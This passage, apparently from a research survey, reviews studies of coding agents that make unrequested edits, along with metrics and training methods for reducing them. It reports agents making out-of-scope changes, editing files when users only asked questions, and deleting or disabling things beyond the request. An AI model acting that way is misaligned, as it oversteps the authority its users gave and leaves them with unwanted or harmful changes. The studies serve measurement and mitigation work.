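Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found a larger effect. They gave each of three agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old branches. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's runs, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with out-of-scope changes. When the researchers added a statement of what the agent could touch, such as only the files in one environment that belonged to one person and one component, none of the 384 runs ended with out-of-scope changes. All three agents also reached the correct final state more often, so they weren't staying in scope by doing nothing.

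The statements probably worked so well because they contained exactly the conditions that the benchmark used for scoring. Yang and colleagues derived them from the reference answers, so the statements were complete and correct. Yang and colleagues did not test the partial or mistaken statements that a busy user would be more likely to write.

Stating in the prompt what an agent may change can help prevent unrequested changes, but it can also make a test misleading. A test with these limits in its prompts measures whether agents obey them, which is what a company that writes limits into every request needs to know. Someone who types "tidy this folder" needs to know whether the agent will notice which files matter, and for that person the same test makes the agent look safer than it is.

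Stating the scope also protects only against dangers that somebody foresaw. A user who writes "keep the old password file" already knows that the file is at risk. Preservation instructions for code repair have the same limit, although a general request to change as little as possible doesn't require the user to list what to keep.

A scenario that leaves out the scope is a fair test of inference only if it contains a clue that a careful person would notice, like the README hints. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old files from a shared folder, and nothing in the prompt or the folder indicates that half of them belong to a colleague. An agent that deletes them all has guessed wrong, but a careful person might have done the same. Running each scenario both with and without the stated scope, as Qu and colleagues did with their 76 pairs, is better than choosing one version, because the difference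 between the two rates shows how much an agent depends on being told the scope.

### Requests that call for no edit

In some tasks, the agent should change nothing. This is true of 87 of the 292 items in *DoGBench*, the benchmark of user documentation described earlier. The main results come from 117 items that the researchers kept private, 35 of which need no edit.

| Model | Needless patches, of 35 | False-edit rate | Needed updates attempted, of 82 |
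|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 71% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 51% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 43% | 94% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 14 | 40% | 91% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 8 | 23% | 80% |
| GLM 5.2 | 6 | 17% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 14% | 79% |

The models that wrote the most needless patches also missed the fewest needed updates. Much of the difference between them may therefore come from how readily they edit, rather than how well they recognise when an edit is needed. The agents' logs partly support this. Once an agent had decided to edit, it seldom reconsidered, even when it later found evidence that the documentation didn't need to change.

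A needless patch to documentation is much less harmful than a deleted database, but maintainers still have to review it and keep it up to date, translators may have to translate it, and readers have to get past details they can't use.

Some of these "needless" patches may have been useful. For some of the no-edit items, the only evidence that no edit was needed is that nobody made a related change to the documentation within 90 days, and a maintainer could have forgotten to make one. Each agent attempted each item only once. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Promptless, a company that builds documentation agents.

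Questions are an even simpler case, because the user hasn't asked for any change. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 recorded sessions between developers and Claude Code and cut each off partway through. A different model then took over from Claude, while another model played the user and made up the results of any commands. In the "only questions" scenario, the simulated user asked one to three questions, such as "why is this slow?", and never requested a change.

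Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. They did so even though their system prompt told them to make the smallest change that fulfilled the request. In one session, the user asked why the code silently fell back to another option instead of stopping, and whether a step would create a duplicate task. Kimi agreed with both criticisms and edited three files. In another, the user asked how feasible something would be, and DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

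Some users may have wanted more than an answer. "Is there a better way to implement this?" can be a polite request for a change, especially in these sessions, where an agent had written all the code. In one case, Kimi wrote in its reasoning that the message was a question but "might be inviting a solution". It then edited the file, though it could have described the solution and asked whether to proceed.

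The rates also depend on what counts as an edit. A person checked ten of the sessions and disagreed with the model judge on three (a kappa of 0.44). In all three, the agent had changed only comments, Markdown text or a context document, which the person did not consider a real edit. Under the judge's written criteria, any change to a file counts, so Lim and Neo kept its verdicts. By the person's standard, about 55% of the sessions that the judge flagged would count, though ten sessions are too few for a reliable estimate.

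### Why precision needs a false-edit rate

Edit precision doesn't work for tasks in which the user requested no edits. An agent that makes one edit has a precision of 0/1 and an agent that makes 50 has a precision of 0/50, so both score zero. An agent that correctly makes none has a precision of 0/0, which is undefined. A benchmark that averages precision over the outputs containing edits would therefore leave out every case in which the agent was right.

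Suppose two agents each answer ten questions. One edits files after a single question and the other after nine. Both have an average precision of zero over the sessions that count. The false-edit rate separates them:

false-edit rate = no-edit tasks in which the agent changed something / all no-edit tasks

It is 10% for one agent and 90% for the other.

A benchmark could instead pool all its tasks and treat each patch as one edit, but then precision depends on the share of tasks that need a patch. In *DoGBench*, GPT-5.5 wrote 79 patches for items that needed one and 25 for items that didn't, a precision of 76%. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 65 and 5 respectively, a precision of 93%. These figures are high partly because 70% of the items needed a patch.

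If the models behaved the same way in a project where only one code change in ten affects the documentation, their precision would be much lower. Out of 1,000 changes, GPT-5.5 would write about 96 needed patches and 643 needless ones, for a precision of 13%. Claude Opus 4.8 would write about 79 needed patches and 129 needless ones, for a precision of 38%. Their false-edit rates would still be 71% and 14%.

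An agent that never edits anything does well on the false-edit rate, as it does on a preservation score. *DoGBench* corrects for this by taking the harmonic mean of the share of no-edit items that an agent left alone and the quality of its patches on the other items, so an agent that never edits scores zero overall. The false-edit rate also doesn't measure how much an agent changed, so it is most useful alongside precision and recall on tasks that do need an edit.

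### The proposed Genie coefficient

*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) proposes a broader measure of the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did. The name combines the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, with the genies of folklore, who carry out a wish without regard to what the wisher wanted.

They distinguish two kinds of behaviour. A "Dionysus" genie misreads the request, as when an agent asked to get some coffee buys a plantation. A "golem" genie does what the user wanted but harms other things, as when an agent hacks an airline to book a flight. Much of the over-generation described in this section is closer to the golem, although an agent that treats a question as an order has misread the request. Neither kind includes ordinary mistakes, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures, or cases where an attacker tricks the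 agent.

The standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. To test whether agents meet it, Schneier and Raghavan suggest giving them tempting shortcuts in a safe copy of a real system, or putting the same request in several contexts that call for different actions. They would weight each failure by the harm it would cause and compare the same model in software that gives it more or less freedom. They also warn against measuring genie behaviour alone, since an agent could get a perfect score by stalling, refusing or asking endless questions.

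The proposal in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) has no formula yet. The paper goes too far when it says that nothing currently scores whether a system does what its user meant, because OverEager-Gen had appeared two months earlier. OverEager-Gen covers only coding agents, but it tests the same models in several products and grades violations by severity.

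Its results also suggest that the reasonable-person standard would be hard to apply. One annotator called 15 of the 50 runs overeager and the other called 19 of the same runs overeager, even though both had seen the program's verdict. Schneier and Raghavan also want scores to reflect an agent's worst behaviour, which would make the scores depend on the number of runs tested. An agent that oversteps in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs and a 99% chance in 500.

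EHO Musings' newsletter post *The Genie Problem* (2026) argues that the proposal measures the wrong thing and that the real problem is "unobserved authority", meaning that people give agents wide powers and then don't watch what they do. The disagreement is clearest in an example from the original essay, in which the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar. The model opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and started a web server before it found the bug.

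Schneier and Raghavan use the example to show how far an agent may go beyond a request. The newsletter's writer asks why the agent had permission to do those things at all, and would tell the agent to find the cause, propose the smallest reasonable fix and wait for approval. In this view, a useful benchmark would count how often an agent takes a consequential step beyond its authority without asking.

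This measure would be easier to score in one respect, because a log shows whether the agent asked, while nobody can look up what the user meant. It would suit the deleted passwords and the disabled permission check. But someone would still have to decide which steps are consequential, which the writer admits is difficult. The measure would also miss most small edits. An agent that answers a question by rewriting three files might get a perfect score if the user could easily undo the changes.

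## Reducing unrequested edits: instructions, training and clean-up

Researchers have tried to reduce unrequested edits by telling models to preserve existing content, training them to make smaller edits, and removing unneeded changes afterwards. Nearly all the controlled experiments use code, where tests can show whether a smaller edit still works.

### Telling the model to keep the original

Zhu and colleagues reran their benchmark of short Python functions with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added to the end of the request and nothing else changed.

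Across the 50 configurations, this cut the average excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and the added cognitive complexity by 26.6%. The average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%. Excess distance fell in every configuration, but the pass rate rose in only 40. DeepSeek R1's pass rate, for example, fell from 82.0% to 78.2%.

The models still differed when given the instruction. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.157, still more than twice Claude Opus 4.7's 0.070 without the instruction. GPT-5.4's excess fell only from 0.327 to 0.285, and its repairs became slightly more complex.

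The wording also matters. Zhu and colleagues tried several versions on one smaller model, Qwen3-14B:

| Added instruction | Tasks passed | Excess distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 | 0.317 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 | 0.249 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 | 0.130 |
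| Stay within three edited lines | 79.3% | 0.024 | 0.060 |

The pass rates differ by at most nine tasks out of 400, which could be chance, but the differences in excess are large. The three-line limit suits this benchmark unusually well because no planted bug needs more than two changed lines. A user who doesn't know the size of the fix could set a limit that rules out a correct repair.

The standard prompt in the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* asks for minimal edits. When Chai and colleagues instead let models debug freely on a sample of 500 programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored less than 60%. Recall fell too, though part of that drop may come from the scoring, which can miss correct fixes in heavily rewritten code.

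Chai and colleagues call such instructions "necessary but insufficient", because models that received them still made many unnecessary edits.

### Why instructions seem to fail on whole repositories

Luo and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion after using the papers and code behind the 28 repair systems in their study to sort the systems by whether their prompts asked for small changes. On average, systems with an explicit instruction changed 209% more lines than the developers did, and systems with no instruction changed 191% more. Systems whose prompts only implied that changes should be small changed 50% more, the least of the three groups.

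However, this compares different systems rather than one system with and without an instruction. The systems also differ in their models, the amount of code available to them and how much they revise their patches. Those that revise repeatedly changed 406% more lines than the developers, compared with 96% more for the rest. A team whose agent writes very large patches also has the most reason to add an instruction against them. Luo and colleagues describe their results as associations, not effects.

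The averages must also leave out some of the data, because the system whose patches were about 150 times the size of the developers' patches would have raised the average of any group that included it far above 209%.

Another possible reason is that the instruction "keep the original code" doesn't forbid additions. An agent working in a repository can keep every existing line and still add a test file, a script and documentation, all of which increase the size of its patch. The models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment returned a single function, so they couldn't add separate files.

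Some models also respond poorly to the request. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to fix real Java bugs "with the minimal change". The average edit grew slightly, from 142.9 to 148.6 characters, although the median shrank from 113 to 104.5. These averages cover only the bugs that the model fixed. It fixed more bugs with the instruction, and the additional ones may have needed larger edits.

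Luo and colleagues' data show that a prompt can shrink repository patches. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the finished patches of four systems and asked for more concise versions. The original patches from one system, SWE-agent, changed 691% more lines than the developers' patches, while the shortened versions changed 42% more. But the number of tasks SWE-agent's patches solved fell from 333 to 303, and the other three systems' patches each solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks. Shortening a finished patch is a different task from writing a small one from the start, because Claude had to decide which parts of another system's work to remove.

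The evidence therefore supports adding a preservation instruction when a model repairs a short piece of code. For whole repositories, the most useful experiment would give the same agent the same tasks with and without the instruction, but none of these studies did this.

### A reward that penalises large repairs

An instruction has to be repeated in every prompt, whereas training can change what a model does by default. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Zhu and colleagues used this reward:

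reward = 0.1 − excess distance, if the repair passes the tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails

A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 scores 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. One with an excess of 0.4 scores 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which is worse than the −0.2 for a wrong answer. A passing repair and a wrong answer score the same when the repair's excess is 0.3.

Training compares each attempt's score with the average for the same bug. Suppose a model makes three attempts: a small correct repair (0.05), a wrong one (−0.2) and a large correct rewrite (−0.3). The average is −0.15, so training encourages the small repair and discourages the other two, especially the rewrite. If the model had made only the wrong repair and the rewrite, the average would be −0.25 and training would encourage the wrong repair.

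This risk is reasonable when every bug has a tiny known fix. It would be greater with ordinary requests, where the only good edit might be a large one or the reference edit might be incomplete.

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programs with planted bugs:

- Supervised training taught it to reproduce the reference fixes.
- Filtered supervised training used the model's own passing repairs, keeping the three smallest of eight attempts.
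- Preference training taught it to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.
- Reinforcement learning used the reward above, with 16 attempts per bug.

They tested each version on the kinds of bugs used in training and on 20 new kinds. To see whether each version had lost general ability, they also tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of ordinary programming problems. The original model scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench.

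| Training | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new kinds | Excess, new kinds | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Filtered supervised | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training seems to have taught the model to reverse particular kinds of bugs rather than to edit carefully. Its excess on new kinds of bugs was low, but that figure includes only the repairs that passed. Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of pass rate and low excess, and was the only method that didn't lower the LiveCodeBench score. Its advantage didn't depend on the extra attempts, since with eight attempts per bug it still passed 76.3% of the new kinds, with an excess of only 0.030.

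When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the model passed 73.5% of the new kinds and had an excess of 0.189, almost four times as high as with the full reward. Adding cognitive complexity to the reward did not help either; the excess was 0.151.

The preference for small edits, trained only on Python, carried over to real Java bugs. On Defects4J bugs confined to one method, the excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.105 to 0.074 for a 14-billion-parameter one. The share of bugs fixed also fell slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0% for the smaller model and from 14.9% to 14.5% for the larger. Because both models fixed so few bugs, these results provide little evidence about how the training would affect a strong coding agent.

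### QiMeng-PRepair: correctness first

*QiMeng-PRepair* describes a gentler reward that needs no reference fix. The model first makes its own training data by planting 32 different sets of bugs in each correct program, and a program keeps the four that differ most from one another. The model then tries to repair them, with this reward:

reward = 1 − β × penalty, if the repair passes the tests

reward = 0, if it fails

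The penalty lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the edit is compared with the model's other correct attempts at the same bug. It applies only if enough attempts pass. In the main Python experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, the threshold was 80% and the penalty's weight, β, was 0.05. A correct repair of average size then scores 0.975, and even a very large one scores at least 0.95, so a wrong answer can never score higher than a correct one. The small penalty can still have a large effect, because when every attempt passes, their scores differ only because of edit size.

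The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Python and Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A "precise" repair passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference fix.

| Version of the model | Python, passed | Python, precise | Verilog, passed | Verilog, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| With a minimal-change instruction | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
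| Trained on correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Trained with the edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training on correctness alone made the model much better at repairing Verilog, but few of its repairs were precise. With the edit penalty, it solved as many tasks, and nearly all its repairs were precise. The Verilog result may be inflated because the training and test programs came from the same collection, and models inserted the bugs in both. The Python test used bugs inserted by people.

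Strengthening the penalty by raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the Python pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8% and the share of precise repairs from 81.6% to 77.9%.

Training can also make a model's attempts less varied. After training, the 3-billion-parameter version passed 79.1% of the Python tasks on a single attempt, up from 53.8%. But it solved 81.1% of them within ten attempts, compared with 86.5% for the original model. Someone who generates many repairs and tests them could therefore be worse off with the trained model.

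The trained models' smaller edits also let them produce text up to 15% faster. Some systems speed up code editing by predicting that the next stretch of output will match the input, and these predictions are right more often when the model changes less.

The gains have not carried over to whole repositories. When Luo and colleagues used PRepair to write patches for SWE-bench, it solved 49 to 102 fewer tasks than the four systems they compared it with. The comparison is uneven, though, because most of those systems use far larger models.

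### PAFT: supervised training with extra weight on unchanged code

Supervised training did badly in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, but Yang and colleagues improved it with PAFT, a method that changes what the model learns from each example. In a typical repair, most of the fixed program is identical to the buggy one. PAFT matches the two versions to find the unchanged tokens, and during training a mistake on one of these counts twice as much as a mistake on a changed token. The model also learns to predict the prompt, in addition to the answer, and training starts with examples that have small diffs before moving to those with large ones.

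Yang and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,535 pairs of buggy and fixed programs from a programming-tutoring dataset. These are the results for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Defects4J, with edit sizes in characters:

| Version of the model | Passed on one attempt | Average edit | Median edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 142.9 | 113.0 |
| With a minimal-change instruction | 8.3% | 148.6 | 104.5 |
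| Standard supervised training | 6.1% | 93.5 | 73.5 |
| PAFT | 10.1% | 80.7 | 42.0 |

Standard training made the model's edits smaller but barely increased the number of bugs it fixed, while PAFT improved both. The other two models improved in the same way. Qwen3-8B's average edit fell from 190.7 to 68.6 characters, and its pass rate rose from 9.7% to 13.0%.

The data may explain the different result for supervised training. Zhu and colleagues' training bugs came from a short list of mechanical changes, which a model can learn to reverse without understanding the program. The tutoring programs contain more varied mistakes, with a median of 11 changed lines per fix.

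The weight on unchanged tokens has to be moderate. When Yang and colleagues raised it from 2 to 4, the model kept slightly more of the original lines, but its pass rate fell from 10.1% to 8.2%. They suggest it had learned to copy too much and edit too little.

Their study also bears on what a reward should measure. Three annotators chose the more reasonable of two working patches for each of 50 bugs. When the measures conflicted, character edit distance matched the annotators' choices well, while the number of changed lines matched them little better than chance. PRepair's penalty counts lines, so a reward based on characters or tokens might be closer to what reviewers want.

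### Removing unneeded code afterwards

Clean-up can work with any agent, including one that nobody can retrain. Goel and colleagues tried three clean-up approaches on patches that had already passed SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests. None used those tests, because a real user wouldn't have them.

In a self-audit, each model had to justify every block of its own patch and drop any it could not. In test-based pruning, a program removed one block at a time and left it out if the remaining tests still passed, using the agent's own tests with or without the repository's existing ones. For early stopping, the researchers took the patch as it stood when the agent's own tests first passed. In the table, precision is the share of removed code blocks that were unneeded under the study's stricter check, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks removed.

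| Clean-up | Patches | Precision | Recall | Patches that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning, agent's tests only | 2,495 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning, with existing tests too | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Early stopping | 3,031 | n/a | n/a | 97.3% |

Early stopping raised the share of needed code only from 0.700 to 0.710, because most of the unneeded code was already there when the agent's tests first passed.

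Pruning found almost twice the share of unneeded code that the self-audit did, but more than half of what it removed was needed. With the existing tests included, it removed 863 blocks, of which about 400 were unneeded, and broke about 270 patches that had worked. It could be used on only 37% of the patches because the others had no separate test command or failed an initial check.

Most of the wrongly removed code did something that neither set of tests covered. In the earlier online shop example, suppose the agent's test checks only that a lower-case discount code is accepted. That test would still pass without the line that saves the upper-case code with the order, so pruning would delete the line.

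A broken patch is usually worse than a few unnecessary lines, so pruning seems better used to suggest deletions for a developer to check than to delete code automatically. The self-audit is safer to automate, but it leaves nearly two-thirds of the unneeded code in place.

### A second model that rewrites the patch

Luo and colleagues trained a separate model, based on Qwen3.5-27B, to make finished patches more concise. It can simplify code as well as delete it. In one case, it replaced four nearly identical `if` blocks with a single loop.

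The 5,540 training examples pair a long patch with a shorter one. In most pairs, GPT-5.2 produced the long patch, either by padding a developer's patch or by writing one from scratch. Other pairs are alternative solutions to the same problem, or come from commits that mixed a fix with unrelated work. The researchers also included 328 patches that were already concise, so that the model would learn to leave some patches unchanged. They used supervised training first, then preference training, which taught the model to prefer the developers' patches to its own longer versions.

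On average, the patches of four repair systems had 242% more changed lines than the developers' patches before refinement and 4% more afterwards. The number of tasks solved rose only from 1,300 to 1,328, because the model repaired 121 patches that had failed but broke 93 that had worked, about 7% of the working patches.

Users with good tests can avoid those losses by keeping the original patch whenever the refined one fails. In the experiment, this prevented every loss and added 23 to 42 solved tasks per system. But the experiment used the same tests to choose between the two patches and to grade the result. With only a repository's existing tests, some broken patches would probably pass, as they did with pruning.

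### What a preference for small edits can suppress

After supervised training alone, Luo and colleagues' model cut too much from the patches it edited. The four systems' original patches solved an average of 325 tasks per system, which fell to 276 after the model's edits. When the same base model was prompted to refine the patches without extra training, the average fell to 293. Adding preference training raised it to 332. The researchers conclude that supervised training had taught the model how to shorten a patch, but not when shortening would break it.

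Instructions can cause similar losses. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, asking GPT-4 for minimal changes raised its share of precise Verilog repairs from 2.3% to 22.1% but lowered its overall pass rate from 69.5% to 56.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on both measures with the same instruction, so the effect depends on the model. Repairs can also fail for reasons other than changing too little. The clearest examples of under-editing are the repairs in the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* that missed a bug without making any unnecessary edits. Those models had been told to make minimal edits, but Chai and colleagues don't report how often this failure occurred without that instruction.

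Pass rates can reveal under-editing only if the tests require the missing change. Suppose the same date-handling bug appears in three functions and the tests cover only one. The smallest passing patch fixes only that function. A careful developer might fix all three or move the shared code into one place, but a reward based on edit size would score that work lower than the one-function patch.

None of the training experiments tested requests for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude refactoring and new features. Their LiveCodeBench result shows that the trained model could still write programs, but it doesn't show whether the model would make a broad change to existing code when a user asked for one.

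Making patches smaller can also mean losing useful tests. In Goel and colleagues' study, tests that agents added caught 102 (22.7%) of the artificial bugs that the benchmark's hidden tests had missed. A penalty on total patch size would discourage agents from writing such tests. Luo and colleagues' model may already have learned to delete them, because SWE-bench stores developers' tests separately from the patches used as the model's training targets. The reported reductions in size don't distinguish deleted tests from deleted code.

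Fewer tests would also make clean-up less reliable, because pruning uses tests to identify needed code. Goel and colleagues propose removing unneeded blocks from the examples used to train agents, instead of penalising size itself. The hidden tests are available during training to check each removal, and the agents' tests could stay.
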